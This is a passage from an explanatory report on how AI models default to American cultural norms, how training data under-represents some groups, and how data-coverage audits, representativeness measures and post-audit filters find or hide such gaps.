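Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second out of 90. But when the researchers compared the ratings with the real survey results, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th. The models defaulted to their own estimates of American norms, which weren't especially accurate. Researchers who used only the survey results could have concluded that there was no American default.

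Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, compared eight models with survey data from China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States on values such as individualism and respect for authority. When the prompt named no country, five models were closest to the United States, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any country. If the study had included more countries, another might have been closest.

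Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They asked models about pictures, for example whether the time shown was "afternoon" or "evening", first without cultural clues and then with clues to one of ten countries. If clues to a country rarely changed a model's answers, they took that country to be close to the model's default. The United States was never the closest country for the three models they report in detail. For two of them, Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B, it was the most distant when users stated their country outright.

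The differences were small, however. Saying "I am from the United States" changed Qwen-32B's answers in about five of 132 conversations (3.8%), while the same statement about China changed them in about two of 132 (1.5%). Miao and colleagues treat the results for individual countries as trends. Words for times of day may also vary less between countries than laws do.

In the same study, researchers asked models to guess the country of a user who had given no clues. The most common answer was that they couldn't tell, but the country they guessed most often was the United States. Qwen-32B guessed it 94% of the time. The models gave prices in dollars but most measurements in metric units, which Americans mostly don't use.

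Word counts explain only some of these defaults. In a large collection of web text, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the chatbots' default to dollars. But about 70% of mentions of speed units were imperial, even though the chatbots default to metric.

After two hints, such as the name of a local shop and a phone number, the models almost always identified the user's country correctly but chose the right units much less often. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap in the best models. Changing the instructions can therefore fix many of these errors without new training data.

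Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, found that the default varied by subject. They asked one Gemini model for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom, sometimes naming one of five countries and sometimes naming none, and measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the metaphors produced when no country was named were significantly closer to the American ones than to another country's. In two, they were closer to the other country's (Japan for success and Brazil for freedom), and in the other 12 there was no significant difference.

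The measure also depends on how the model portrays the other countries. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 involved a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside. An image that specific is unlike almost anything else, so the default could look American partly because the model's portrayal of India is so narrow.

These results rule out a single default culture for every question. Chatbots may still default to the US on particular subjects, and the evidence is strongest for practical facts, prices and advice on how to behave. Image generators also have mixed defaults, as the opposite results for women and men in Gemini's and GPT's pictures showed.

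### From training text to answers

Most chatbot developers don't publish their training data, which makes it hard to trace a default to its source. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024), Li, Goel and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model whose pretraining text anyone can search. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They then searched the pretraining text for the foods and clothes that appeared in the completions.

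For each item and culture, the team counted the documents that mention both close together and are mainly about that culture. They divided this by the number of documents that mention the item at all:

**contribution score = documents that link the item to the culture ÷ all documents that mention the item**

If an item's score for one culture was far above its scores for the others, the team concluded that the model had memorised the item's link to that culture. Biryani, for example, scored much higher for India than for most other cultures. A general item such as roast turkey did not score far higher for any one culture.

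The model produced more memorised items for cultures that more documents mentioned, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures but at least one piece of clothing for only 45. When it lacked a local item, it often used one from a culture mentioned in more documents, such as describing Koreans as wearing kimonos.

Most answers weren't specific to any culture. Items the model named for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken and T-shirts, appeared in 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. Memorised items appeared in only 4% and 1%. Almost all the general clothing words were at least 1,000 times as common in the training text as the memorised ones. People everywhere wear T-shirts, so these answers aren't necessarily wrong, but they make cultures look alike.

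This is the most direct evidence here that the amount of text about a culture affects what a model produces. The share of memorised foods in the responses ranged from zero for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico. The training data seems to contain too little about Trinidad. But for many other cultures, the model had learned some local items and still used the common words more often, so adding a few documents about local clothes might not change its usual answer.

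The study didn't retrain the model with different text, so the correlations don't prove causation. Something else about a culture, such as how distinctive its dishes are, could also affect the results. Every prompt named a culture, so the results can't show why a model assumes the user lives in the United States when nobody mentions a country.

### Suggestions for Indian writers

Defaults can also change what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, received GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words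 that they could accept by pressing one key.

The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any country, but its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival. Indians who wrote with the suggestions moved towards American writing styles, both in what they chose and in how they described it. Some wrote about Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions also made texts within each country more alike.

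Indians relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, with suggested text making up 53% of their essays on average, compared with 42% for Americans. With suggestions, Indians finished a text 35% faster and Americans 30% faster, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more efficiency from the tool, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts (63.5% against 59.4%), but that difference is too small to mean much with so few people.

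The experiment can't show whether the effect lasts after someone stops using the tool. The Indian participants also worked on an international online platform, so they may have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians. The effect could differ for other Indians.

The study didn't examine GPT-4o's training data either, but the suggestions look like a default error. In a preliminary check, the model gave much the same suggestions whether or not the researchers asked for American ones, and it switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian details. The model was likely to suggest pizza to writers who paused after "My favorite food is", but those who began with the name of an Indian dish could get more suitable help.

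## How a data-coverage audit finds missing groups

In most of these cases, researchers found the problem by testing a finished model. A **coverage audit** is a systematic check of which groups, traits and situations a dataset contains too rarely, and developers can run one before training a model. Counting one trait at a time isn't enough, because a dataset can include plenty of children and plenty of people from the south of a country but hardly any southern children. Computer scientists have found efficient ways to search through such combinations. But the searches need a record of each person's traits, and many image collections don't have one.

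### Population, uses and attributes

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) study audits of how AI systems cope with changed conditions. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, they argue that auditors need a specific claim, a scope and a criterion for passing before they can judge any evidence. In a coverage audit, the claim might be that a set of medical records includes at least 30 patients from every combination of region, age group and sex that a clinic treats.

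The intended use determines which groups belong in the claim. A program for an adult ward doesn't need records of children, but the same program in a general hospital does. The auditors then choose which attributes to check from those recorded in the data. Many of the public medical datasets in the review of children's scans would fail at this step because they don't include ages.

Most coverage searches need attributes with only a few possible values, so auditors have to sort ages into bands. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Representation Bias in Data* that the result can depend on where the bands are divided, since a 35-year-old may count as young and a 36-year-old as old. They also describe a method without bands, which checks whether enough records lie within a certain distance of a given point, though the auditor has to choose and justify that distance.

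A data-coverage audit can't find gaps in a trait that the dataset doesn't record, and some traits go unrecorded because too few people have them. In *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose asking people which facts about themselves matter to a decision, then keeping the facts that enough people mention. They point out that any such cut-off is most likely to exclude facts that matter for small groups, because fewer people share them. They tested their method only on synthetic data, and it concerns which information a model uses, not how many people from each group are in the data.

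### Patterns and counts

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, precisely define the terms used in the rest of the audit. A *pattern* gives each attribute either a specific value or an X, which stands for any value. If the attributes are region, age group and sex, the pattern (southern, child, X) describes southern children, and (X, X, female) describes women and girls. The *count* of a pattern is the number of people in the dataset who match it. A pattern is *covered* if its count reaches a chosen minimum, called the threshold, and *uncovered* if it doesn't.

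Suppose a dataset contains these 1,000 people, and the threshold is 30:

| Region | Men | Women | Boys | Girls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 420 | 380 | 60 | 50 | 910 |
| Southern | 45 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 90 |
| Total | 465 | 420 | 63 | 52 | 1,000 |

There are 115 children and 90 southerners, so both groups pass. But there are only five southern children, so that pattern is uncovered. Southern boys and southern girls must be uncovered too, because a subgroup can't have more people than the group that contains it.

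Asudeh and colleagues look for the broadest description of a gap to avoid listing the same gap three times. A pattern's *parents* are the patterns made by replacing one of its specific values with an X. A **maximal uncovered pattern** has a count below the threshold, but all its parents reach it. "Southern children" qualifies because its count is below the threshold and both its parents, "southerners" (90) and "children" (115), reach it. "Southern boys" doesn't qualify, because its parent "southern children" is also uncovered. "Southern children" is the only maximal uncovered pattern in this dataset.

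### How many examples are enough

Any threshold from 6 to 40 gives the same result for these 1,000 people. At 50, the maximal uncovered patterns are southern children, southern males (48) and southern females (42). At 100, they are southerners as a whole (90), boys (63) and girls (52). An audit report that doesn't justify its threshold is therefore hard to interpret.

Asudeh and colleagues cite advice from survey research to include 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup, and a statistical rule of thumb of about 30. These rules are meant for estimating statistics such as averages. In the example of a hundred people, having 30 people in the minority group instead of five would cut the typical error in the group's average from about 1.8 to 0.7. A neural network learning what a heart or a face looks like may need far more than 30 examples.

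A better way to set the threshold is to add examples of a group in steps and see when a model stops improving. Asudeh and colleagues did this with the COMPAS dataset, which contains the criminal records of 6,889 people in the United States, including 100 Hispanic women. They set aside 20 of these women for testing and trained a simple model to predict reoffending with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others in the data. With none in the training data, the model was less than 50% accurate for Hispanic women. Accuracy rose as the team added more, and the gains slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy was 76% every time, so the problem was not visible in that figure. With only 20 women in the test, each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points, so 40 is a rough estimate.

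The right threshold also depends on the task. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) used only pictures of people without glasses to train a network to detect closed eyes, a task that could help identify drowsy drivers. The network was 91.5% accurate overall but 81% accurate for people with glasses. The gap narrowed as the team added pictures of people with glasses, up to 100 with open eyes and 100 with closed eyes. In another test, they trained a network to classify gender using only white people's faces. Its accuracy was only about 1% lower for Black people than overall, so there was a much smaller gap for extra pictures to close.

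### Searching for the gaps

The example has 27 patterns, because each of the three attributes can take either of its two values or an X. In general:

**number of patterns = (values of attribute 1 + 1) × (values of attribute 2 + 1) × …**

Thirteen yes-or-no attributes define about 1.6 million possible subgroups, including those that specify only some of the attributes. Asudeh and colleagues describe three searches that skip most of the counting by using the fact that a subgroup is never larger than the group that contains it.

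The first, Pattern-Breaker, moves from general patterns to specific ones. In the example, it counts everybody, then the six groups defined by one trait, then the twelve defined by two. When it finds that southern children are uncovered, it records the pattern and doesn't count southern boys or girls. It is quick when the gaps are broad but slow when most patterns are covered.

Pattern-Combiner starts by counting the most specific patterns, which are the eight full combinations. Six of them reach 30, so every broader group that includes one of those six must also reach 30. The only broader group that includes none of them is southern children, and its count is 3 + 2 = 5.

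DeepDiver follows one branch down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then moves up through any uncovered parents until it finds a maximal one. It can then skip everything directly above and below that pattern. In the team's tests, it was generally at least as fast as the other two.

No method can be fast on every dataset, though. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no *polynomial-time* algorithm can always list every maximal uncovered pattern. Such an algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. They construct a dataset that has too many of these patterns to list within that time.

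Take an even number of people, *n*, and the same number of yes-or-no attributes. Each person has a "yes" for one attribute, a different one for each person, and a "no" for all the others. Set the threshold at *n*/2 + 1. Now consider any pattern that requires "no" for half of the attributes and allows any value for the rest. It rules out *n*/2 people and leaves *n*/2, one too few. Dropping any one of the requirements lets one person back in, which is enough to reach the threshold. Every such pattern is therefore maximal, and there are as many of them as there are ways to choose half of the attributes:

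**number of ways to choose half = n! ÷ ((n/2)! × (n/2)!)**

Here *n*! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*. For 40 people and 40 attributes, the result is about 138 billion, and any algorithm needs at least one step to write down each pattern. The published proof wrongly puts the total above 2ⁿ. With four people, the total is 10 (six patterns of this kind and four that require a single "yes"), while 2⁴ is 16. But the total is always at least 2ⁿ ÷ (*n* + 1), which also grows exponentially, so the proof's conclusion holds.

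Real datasets are usually easier to search. All three searches finished in under two minutes on a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes. When the search was limited to gaps defined by one or two traits, DeepDiver handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds. This limit also keeps the list of results short enough to read. A sample of 1,000 listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns at a threshold of 50, but only one involved a single trait and fewer than 40 involved two.

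### Which gaps matter

Somebody who knows the subject has to review the list of missing combinations, because some are impossible or very unlikely, such as teenagers with graduate degrees, while others could matter a great deal. In the COMPAS data, every single trait passed a threshold of 10 records, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, the broadest combinations of traits that fell below it. One was widowed Hispanic people. The data included only two, both of whom had offended several times, and two people are far too few to draw conclusions about widowed Hispanic people in general.

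Whether a gap harms a model depends partly on where it is. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which models learned to tell whether a point in a picture was inside the outline of a cat. When the researchers removed the training points around one ear, the models drew the outline straight across the gap. They missed 54% of the cat's points in that area, compared with less than 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline made little difference. A gap is most harmful where the right answer changes, as it does between the hearts of adults and babies.

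Developers who already have a trained model can search for groups with high error rates instead of low counts. Shahbazi and colleagues describe one program that does this, SliceFinder, which looks for large groups on which a model does significantly worse than on everyone else. It needs test data labeled with the right answers, and it may miss very small groups, because with only five southern children in the test data, for example, even a serious failure might not be statistically significant.

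### What to collect

The dataset of 1,000 people needs 25 more southern children to reach the threshold of 30. If all 25 were boys, the original gap would close, but "southern girls" would become a maximal uncovered pattern with a count of two. To get at least 30 of each sex, the developers would need 27 more boys and 28 more girls. They therefore have to set a limit on how many traits they combine when they apply the threshold.

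One new person can help fill more than one gap. If a dataset has too few widowed people and too few Hispanic people, for example, a widowed Hispanic person counts towards both. Asudeh and colleagues want the shortest list of profiles (full combinations of traits) that includes at least one match for every gap. This is a version of the *hitting set* problem, and computer scientists know of no fast method that always finds the shortest list. The team uses a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the profile that matches the most remaining gaps until none are left. The resulting list can be longer than necessary, but at most by a factor that grows slowly with the number of gaps.

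For the COMPAS data, the team first ruled out people of unknown marital status and people under 20 who weren't single. The greedy method then covered the remaining two-trait gaps with five profiles, such as widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40. The method doesn't determine how many people to recruit for each profile, so developers still have to calculate the shortfalls. The computation usually takes seconds, and most of the effort goes into finding people and collecting and cleaning their data.

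### Coverage, balance and representativeness

Two other measures compare groups' shares instead of checking for a minimum number. The *representation rate* measures how evenly a dataset is divided:

**representation rate = size of the smallest group ÷ size of the largest group**

A rate of 1 means all the groups are the same size. In an example from Shahbazi and colleagues, a dataset of 1,000 people with a required rate of 0.8 must include at least 445 women if women are the smaller group. With a minimum count of 100, 100 women would be enough. In the dataset of northerners and southerners, the rate for the four combinations of region and age group is 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.006.

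The **Global Representativeness Index** compares a dataset with a population. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, developed it for surveys and also recommend it for auditing training data. It is based on *total variation distance*, the fraction of a dataset that would have to move to other groups for its shares to match the population's:

**index = 1 − ½ × (sum over all groups of |share in the dataset − share in the population|)**

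Suppose children make up 25% of the population but 11.5% of the dataset. The share of children is then 13.5 percentage points too low, and the share of adults is 13.5 points too high. The formula adds these two gaps and halves the total, because each misplaced person is counted once in each gap. The index is therefore 1 − ½ × (0.135 + 0.135) = 0.865, which Hadfield and Konya would class as "excellent".

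Adding region doesn't necessarily reveal the gap. If 9% of the population live in the south, as in the dataset, and a quarter of the people in each region are children, the index for the four groups is still 0.865. Replacing all five southern children with southern adults would lower it only to 0.860. Here is how all three measures score four different datasets, assuming that population:

| Dataset | Southern children | All four groups reach 30? | Representation rate | Index |
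|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 people in the example | 5 | No | 0.006 | 0.865 |
| 10,000 people with the same shares | 50 | Yes | 0.006 | 0.865 |
| 1,200 people who match the population exactly | 27 | No | 0.033 | 1.000 |
| 80 people, 20 from each group | 20 | No | 1.000 | 0.568 |

Shahbazi and colleagues say that the representation rate gives stronger guarantees than coverage but is harder to achieve. The last row shows that this isn't always true, because a very small dataset can be perfectly balanced without having enough examples of any group.

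Hadfield and Konya recommend publishing the *effective sample size* alongside the index. When analysts give more weight to people from underrepresented groups, their estimates become less precise. With weights for region and age, the 1,000 people in the example give estimates about as precise as those from 828 people in a perfectly matched sample. The effective sample size is more sensitive to missing groups than the index is, but it describes estimates for the whole population, so it can also be high when the sample includes only five southern children.

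The index also depends on how finely auditors divide the population. Surveys of about 1,000 people from around 60 countries scored an average of 0.99 when divided by gender, but only 0.34 when divided by country, gender and age together. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79 with the finer division. Hadfield and Konya's software for calculating the index is free, but it needs population figures for every group, and its data on religion date from 2010. Coverage and the representation rate need only the labels in the dataset.

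### Images without labels

Many image collections don't record who is in each picture. Labelling every picture by hand would allow an ordinary coverage search, but is expensive for large collections. Mousavi and colleagues reduce the number of questions by showing people up to 50 pictures at once and asking, for example, whether any picture shows a woman.

If the answer is no, the program drops all 50 pictures from the search. If it is yes, the program splits the set in half and repeats the question for each half. When the first half contains no women, the second must contain at least one, so the program skips that question. The search stops once the number of non-overlapping sets with a "yes" reaches the threshold, because each of those sets contains at least one woman. In one example with 16 pictures and a threshold of three, this took seven questions.

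The team tried the method with paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 1,522 photographs, 215 of them of women, and a threshold of 50. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The search needed 74 questions, while checking one photograph at a time would have taken 342. That comparison somewhat overstates how much work the method saves, since answering one question can mean looking at 50 photographs. In three runs with different quality checks, the workers gave 660 answers, of which 1.36% were wrong. The total cost was $52.92, including Amazon's fees.

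Showing that a group is missing usually takes more work than showing that it is there. In a set of 3,000 pictures, the search needed 51 questions when there were 200 women, but 221 when there were only 20. With only 20, it couldn't stop early and had to rule out nearly all the other pictures.

Software can label pictures more cheaply, but its errors can hide the gap auditors are looking for. Mousavi's team ran DeepFace, a popular face-analysis program, on the 3,000 pictures with 20 women. It labelled 96.5% of all the pictures correctly, but only 8% of those it labelled as women showed women. That works out to about 100 pictures labelled as women, only eight of them correctly. An auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the dataset easily reached a threshold of 50 women.

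The 8% figure is so low mainly because there were so few women, just as few children in the Lunit test had enlarged hearts. The program mislabelled only about 3% of the men. The imported bias is clearer in its errors on women, because it labelled about 12 of the 20 as men. A labelling program can have coverage gaps of its own, and it may do worst on the groups that an audit needs to find.

People can also start by checking the software's labels. On a set of 994 photographs where DeepFace was nearly always right when it labelled someone a woman, this cut the number of questions from 80 to 14. On a set of 3,000 pictures with 20 women, it cut the number from 221 to 134. But with 200 women in 3,000 pictures, it raised the number from 51 to 97, because people had to sort out so many wrong labels.

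### Rare features within a class

A dataset can contain enough pictures of a thing but too few that show it with a particular feature. In the earlier soap example, only 10 of the 1,000 photographs labelled "soap" showed a plain yellow block on a table. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, measure this for every pairing of a class, such as a bird species, with a concept, such as a wing colour:

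**class–concept coverage = pictures of the class that show the concept ÷ all pictures of the class**

For the plain block of soap, this is 1%. The team calculated it for five image datasets, including these three:

| Dataset | Training pictures | Class–concept pairs | Pairs with coverage under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 162,770 | 78 | 26.9% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 5,394 | 62,400 | 67.2% |
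| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 413 | 56 | 33.9% |

Class–concept coverage is the share of a class's pictures that show a given concept. A bird species in CUB has about 27 training pictures on average, so 5% coverage is about one picture. More than half of the species–feature pairs in CUB have no pictures, and some of those combinations don't exist in nature. The calculation is simple once someone has marked the features in each picture, but CUB has 312 features to mark.

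Ahammed and colleagues also tested whether models learn rare pairs less well. They measured how well a simple classifier could detect each concept from the internal numbers that a trained network produces for each picture. Their measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a concept or detects one that is absent. In a standard network, the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage outscored the quarter with the lowest by 0.087 for CelebA, 0.030 for CUB and 0.051 for Derm7pt.

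This shows an association between rare pairs and weaker representations, but the team's more direct test doesn't show that rarity was the cause. They chose 24 pairs from the bird dataset and removed the training evidence for them in steps. When all of it was gone, the average score of a network trained to recognise the concepts had fallen only from 0.675 to 0.665, well within the margin of error. The score for the team's own method, which uses information from related pairs to represent rare ones, rose from 0.679 to 0.682.

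The networks could still learn each species from its other features and each feature from other species, which may be why they lost so little. They also started from DINOv3, which had already learned from a huge number of other pictures. Some of the original difference between common and rare pairs may come from the scoring, because F1 tends to be lower when few test pictures show a concept. This happens for the same reason that so few of the people DeepFace labeled as women were women.

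## What coverage audits miss, and what the law asks of them

A dataset can pass a coverage audit and still produce a model that works badly for some groups. Auditors can count only traits that somebody recorded, and their counts don't show how good the examples are or which ones developers will remove before training. From December 2027, European law will require the developers of many high-risk AI systems to use "sufficiently representative" data, but it doesn't set a minimum number of examples for any group.

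### Traits that nobody recorded

Skin diseases can look different on light and dark skin, so auditors would want to count the images in a collection by skin type, but they usually can't. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) cites a review of 232 studies on detecting skin cancer with AI. Only about three of them (1.3%) described the patients' skin type.

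Software can guess a missing trait, but its mistakes can hide a gap, as DeepFace's did in the set of 3,000 pictures with 20 women. Text classifiers make similar mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. They used a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets, then had three native speakers check some of the results from one collection, C4.

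The native speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50–60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it had rated more than 90% likely. Many of the wrongly labelled texts were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier identified the dialect in at most 0.18% of the documents in any collection, so the true share may be even smaller, unless the classifier also missed many texts.

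Asking people to describe themselves avoids this guesswork. It costs more, though, and some people have good reasons not to answer.

### Poor examples of a group

The native speakers also thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't look as if a person had written them. Others came from companies that had borrowed the dialect for social media posts.

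About 12% of the texts the classifier picked out from C4 shared wording with hip-hop lyrics. Even authentic lyrics are a poor guide to how most speakers of the dialect would write to a chatbot. The native speakers rated about a quarter of the C4 texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than they would have by chance, so that share is very uncertain.

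Counting also can't reveal wrong labels. Dermatologists often label skin images by eye, and Dowie notes that often no biopsy confirms the diagnosis. A harmless mole labelled "melanoma" still counts towards the minimum number of melanomas.

Auditors can catch some of these faults by checking a random sample with people from the group or with a more reliable test. Daneshjou and colleagues, whose work Dowie reviews, assembled skin images with diagnoses confirmed in the laboratory. Training on these images improved results on both lighter and darker skin and narrowed the gap between them. The images were more diverse and better labelled than many others, so it's hard to tell how much each difference helped.

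### Equal numbers of skin images

Even with good examples, equal numbers from each group may not produce equal accuracy. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, tested this with two common skin cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. Aggarwal took a neural network already trained on more than a million general images and retrained its last layer to tell the two cancers apart. Aggarwal trained one version on 150 images of lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and another on 150 images of darker skin (types IV and V). Half of each set showed melanoma.

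Aggarwal tested each version on 30 new images of the skin types it had learned from. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Cancer | Lighter skin, correct | Darker skin, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Both | 17 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The difference is only two images. Tossing a coin would also get about 15 of 30 right, so by this measure the darker-skin version had learned nothing useful, and the lighter-skin version hardly did better. The paper also gives conflicting AUC figures for the darker-skin version, with an average of 0.500 in the text but 0.57 and 0.53 for the two cancers in a table. Each version also had its own test images, so one set may have been harder.

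Aggarwal concludes that developers need more images of darker skin than of lighter skin to get equal performance. The experiment is far too small to establish that, but there is a plausible reason for it. Aggarwal suggests that skin diseases may vary more in appearance on darker skin. In the example of a hundred people, the typical error in a group's average follows this rule:

**typical error = spread of values in the group ÷ √(number of examples)**

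A group with twice the spread therefore needs four times as many examples to reach the same typical error. Aggarwal also suggests that a diseased patch may stand out less from darker skin. If so, more images of the same kind might not help much, and better lighting or cameras could help more.

The face recognition experiments, in which balanced training left gaps in accuracy, are stronger evidence that equal numbers aren't enough. Images of darker skin are still worth collecting. Dowie reviewed eight studies and found that training on more diverse images generally improved accuracy on darker skin. The size of the benefit can depend on the measure. Rezk and colleagues found that a more diverse training set, which included artificial images, raised overall accuracy from 88% to 94% but sensitivity only from 72% to 73%, so most of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

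### Filters applied after the audit

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They use automatic filters to remove offensive, badly written or mislabelled material, which can change the mix of people in a dataset after an audit.

*Who's in and who's out?* examines the filter that kept more English captions than others, which scores how well a caption fits its picture. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million captioned pictures from the web and kept the best-scoring 30%, as developers had done. They used face-analysis software on a sample and found about 11,000 pictures with a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards.

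In other words, the number of men for every 100 women rose from about 142 to 164. The filter kept pictures of men only 3.8 percentage points more often than pictures of women, but it removed so many pictures that this small difference changed the ratio considerably. It also removed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity terms, and pictures from non-Western websites more often than those from Western ones.

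The software's guesses about gender could be wrong, and the researchers didn't show that the filter responded to gender itself. For example, pictures of men might come more often from websites with careful captions. But whatever the reason, an auditor who counted the pictures before filtering would have had the wrong numbers.

Text filters can have larger effects. The developers of C4 removed every page that contained a word from a block list. This removed about 8% of the whole collection but 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language, according to Deas and colleagues. Some of that was intentional, because the list removed many texts that the native speakers considered unsuitable for training.

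Deas's team then tested 16 newer filters, which score a text's language, quality or offensiveness instead of looking for single words. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans. Most of the 16 favored transcripts of everyday conversation over tweets or lyrics, but the web has few such transcripts. Loosening the filters wouldn't add more, so developers would have to find other sources.

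*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four text filters on sentences from the web. A list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of mentions of transgender people (3.5%) than of people who aren't transgender (5.7%).

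These rates are easy to misread because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 8 of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group, 50 of them because of the list. The list's rate would be 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it removed far more sentences about the second. The study is a good reason to check what filters remove, but it doesn't show what share of all the text about each group they remove.

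The team also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the material that the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine warts. That figure probably overstates how often filters make mistakes in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

One remedy is to repeat the audit after every filtering step and publish the counts from before and after. This still won't cover changes made in post-training, which seemed to strengthen chatbots' tendency to default to the US.

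### Disability and very small groups

Disability is the hardest characteristic for training data to cover, because people with the same condition can differ greatly and many conditions are rare. Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, argues in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that representative data may be practically impossible to obtain for some groups. Under human rights law, disability arises from the interaction between a person's long-term impairment and the barriers around them. A medical record describes the impairment but may omit the barriers, such as a workplace without a lift.

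Covering rare conditions also takes very large samples. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a random sample would need about 300,000 people to include 30 with the condition. To include 30 in each of six equally large groups by age and sex, it would need about 1.8 million. Developers could instead recruit people with the condition directly, which would improve coverage but make the sample less representative. Even then, if the condition affects each person differently, the model may still learn little from 30 people about the next one.

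Collecting more detail also makes people easier to identify. Duell-Piening points out that a few linked facts, such as a person's disability, sexual orientation and migration background, can reveal who they are. Some people feel forced to disclose a disability when they need a service and have no alternative. A rule that rewards developers for collecting more data could add to that pressure.

The essay makes a strong case that developers can't cover every disability by collecting data. It reports no experiments, and it doesn't show that data is useless for larger groups, such as wheelchair users. Duell-Piening says the evidence that disability data reduces bias is poor, but that is also a reason to test the data's effect before giving up on collecting it.

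One alternative is to test a system on people far from the average and report its worst result for any group alongside its overall accuracy. This needs fewer people than training does, but very small tests are unreliable. If a model is wrong for one in five people with a condition, a test on five of them will find no errors about a third of the time.

An organisation can also let a person decide unusual cases. That works only if somebody notices a case is unusual and the reviewer is willing to overrule the computer. Duell-Piening notes that people tend to favour a computer's recommendation. For decisions with serious consequences, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit, it may be better not to use the system for people unlike those in its training data.

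Duell-Piening also mentions a proposal by the researcher Wald to personalise systems instead of classifying people. For example, a speech recogniser could adapt to one user's voice without a category for that user's speech. This suits a tool that someone uses every day, but it would help much less with a program that judges a job applicant once.

### What a broad test set reveals

Outsiders can't audit training data that a company keeps secret. Deas and colleagues, for instance, couldn't examine the text used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3. Outsiders can still test the finished model if they have suitable test data.

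In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), a team at Sony AI describes FHIBE, one of the most detailed test sets for pictures of people. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All of them agreed to this use and can withdraw later. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 6% from North America. The people reported their own ancestry, pronouns and age, along with details such as hairstyle. The dataset also records the lighting, the camera and the position of each visible part of the body.

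These details can explain why a program makes more errors on one group, which a comparison between groups would not. One face detector did worse on people who use "he" than on people who use "she", partly because it often missed bald men. Three face recognition programs were less accurate for people who use "she", and researchers traced this to hairstyles that varied more from one picture to the next. A developer could respond by making the program handle changes of hairstyle better, without collecting more pictures of women.

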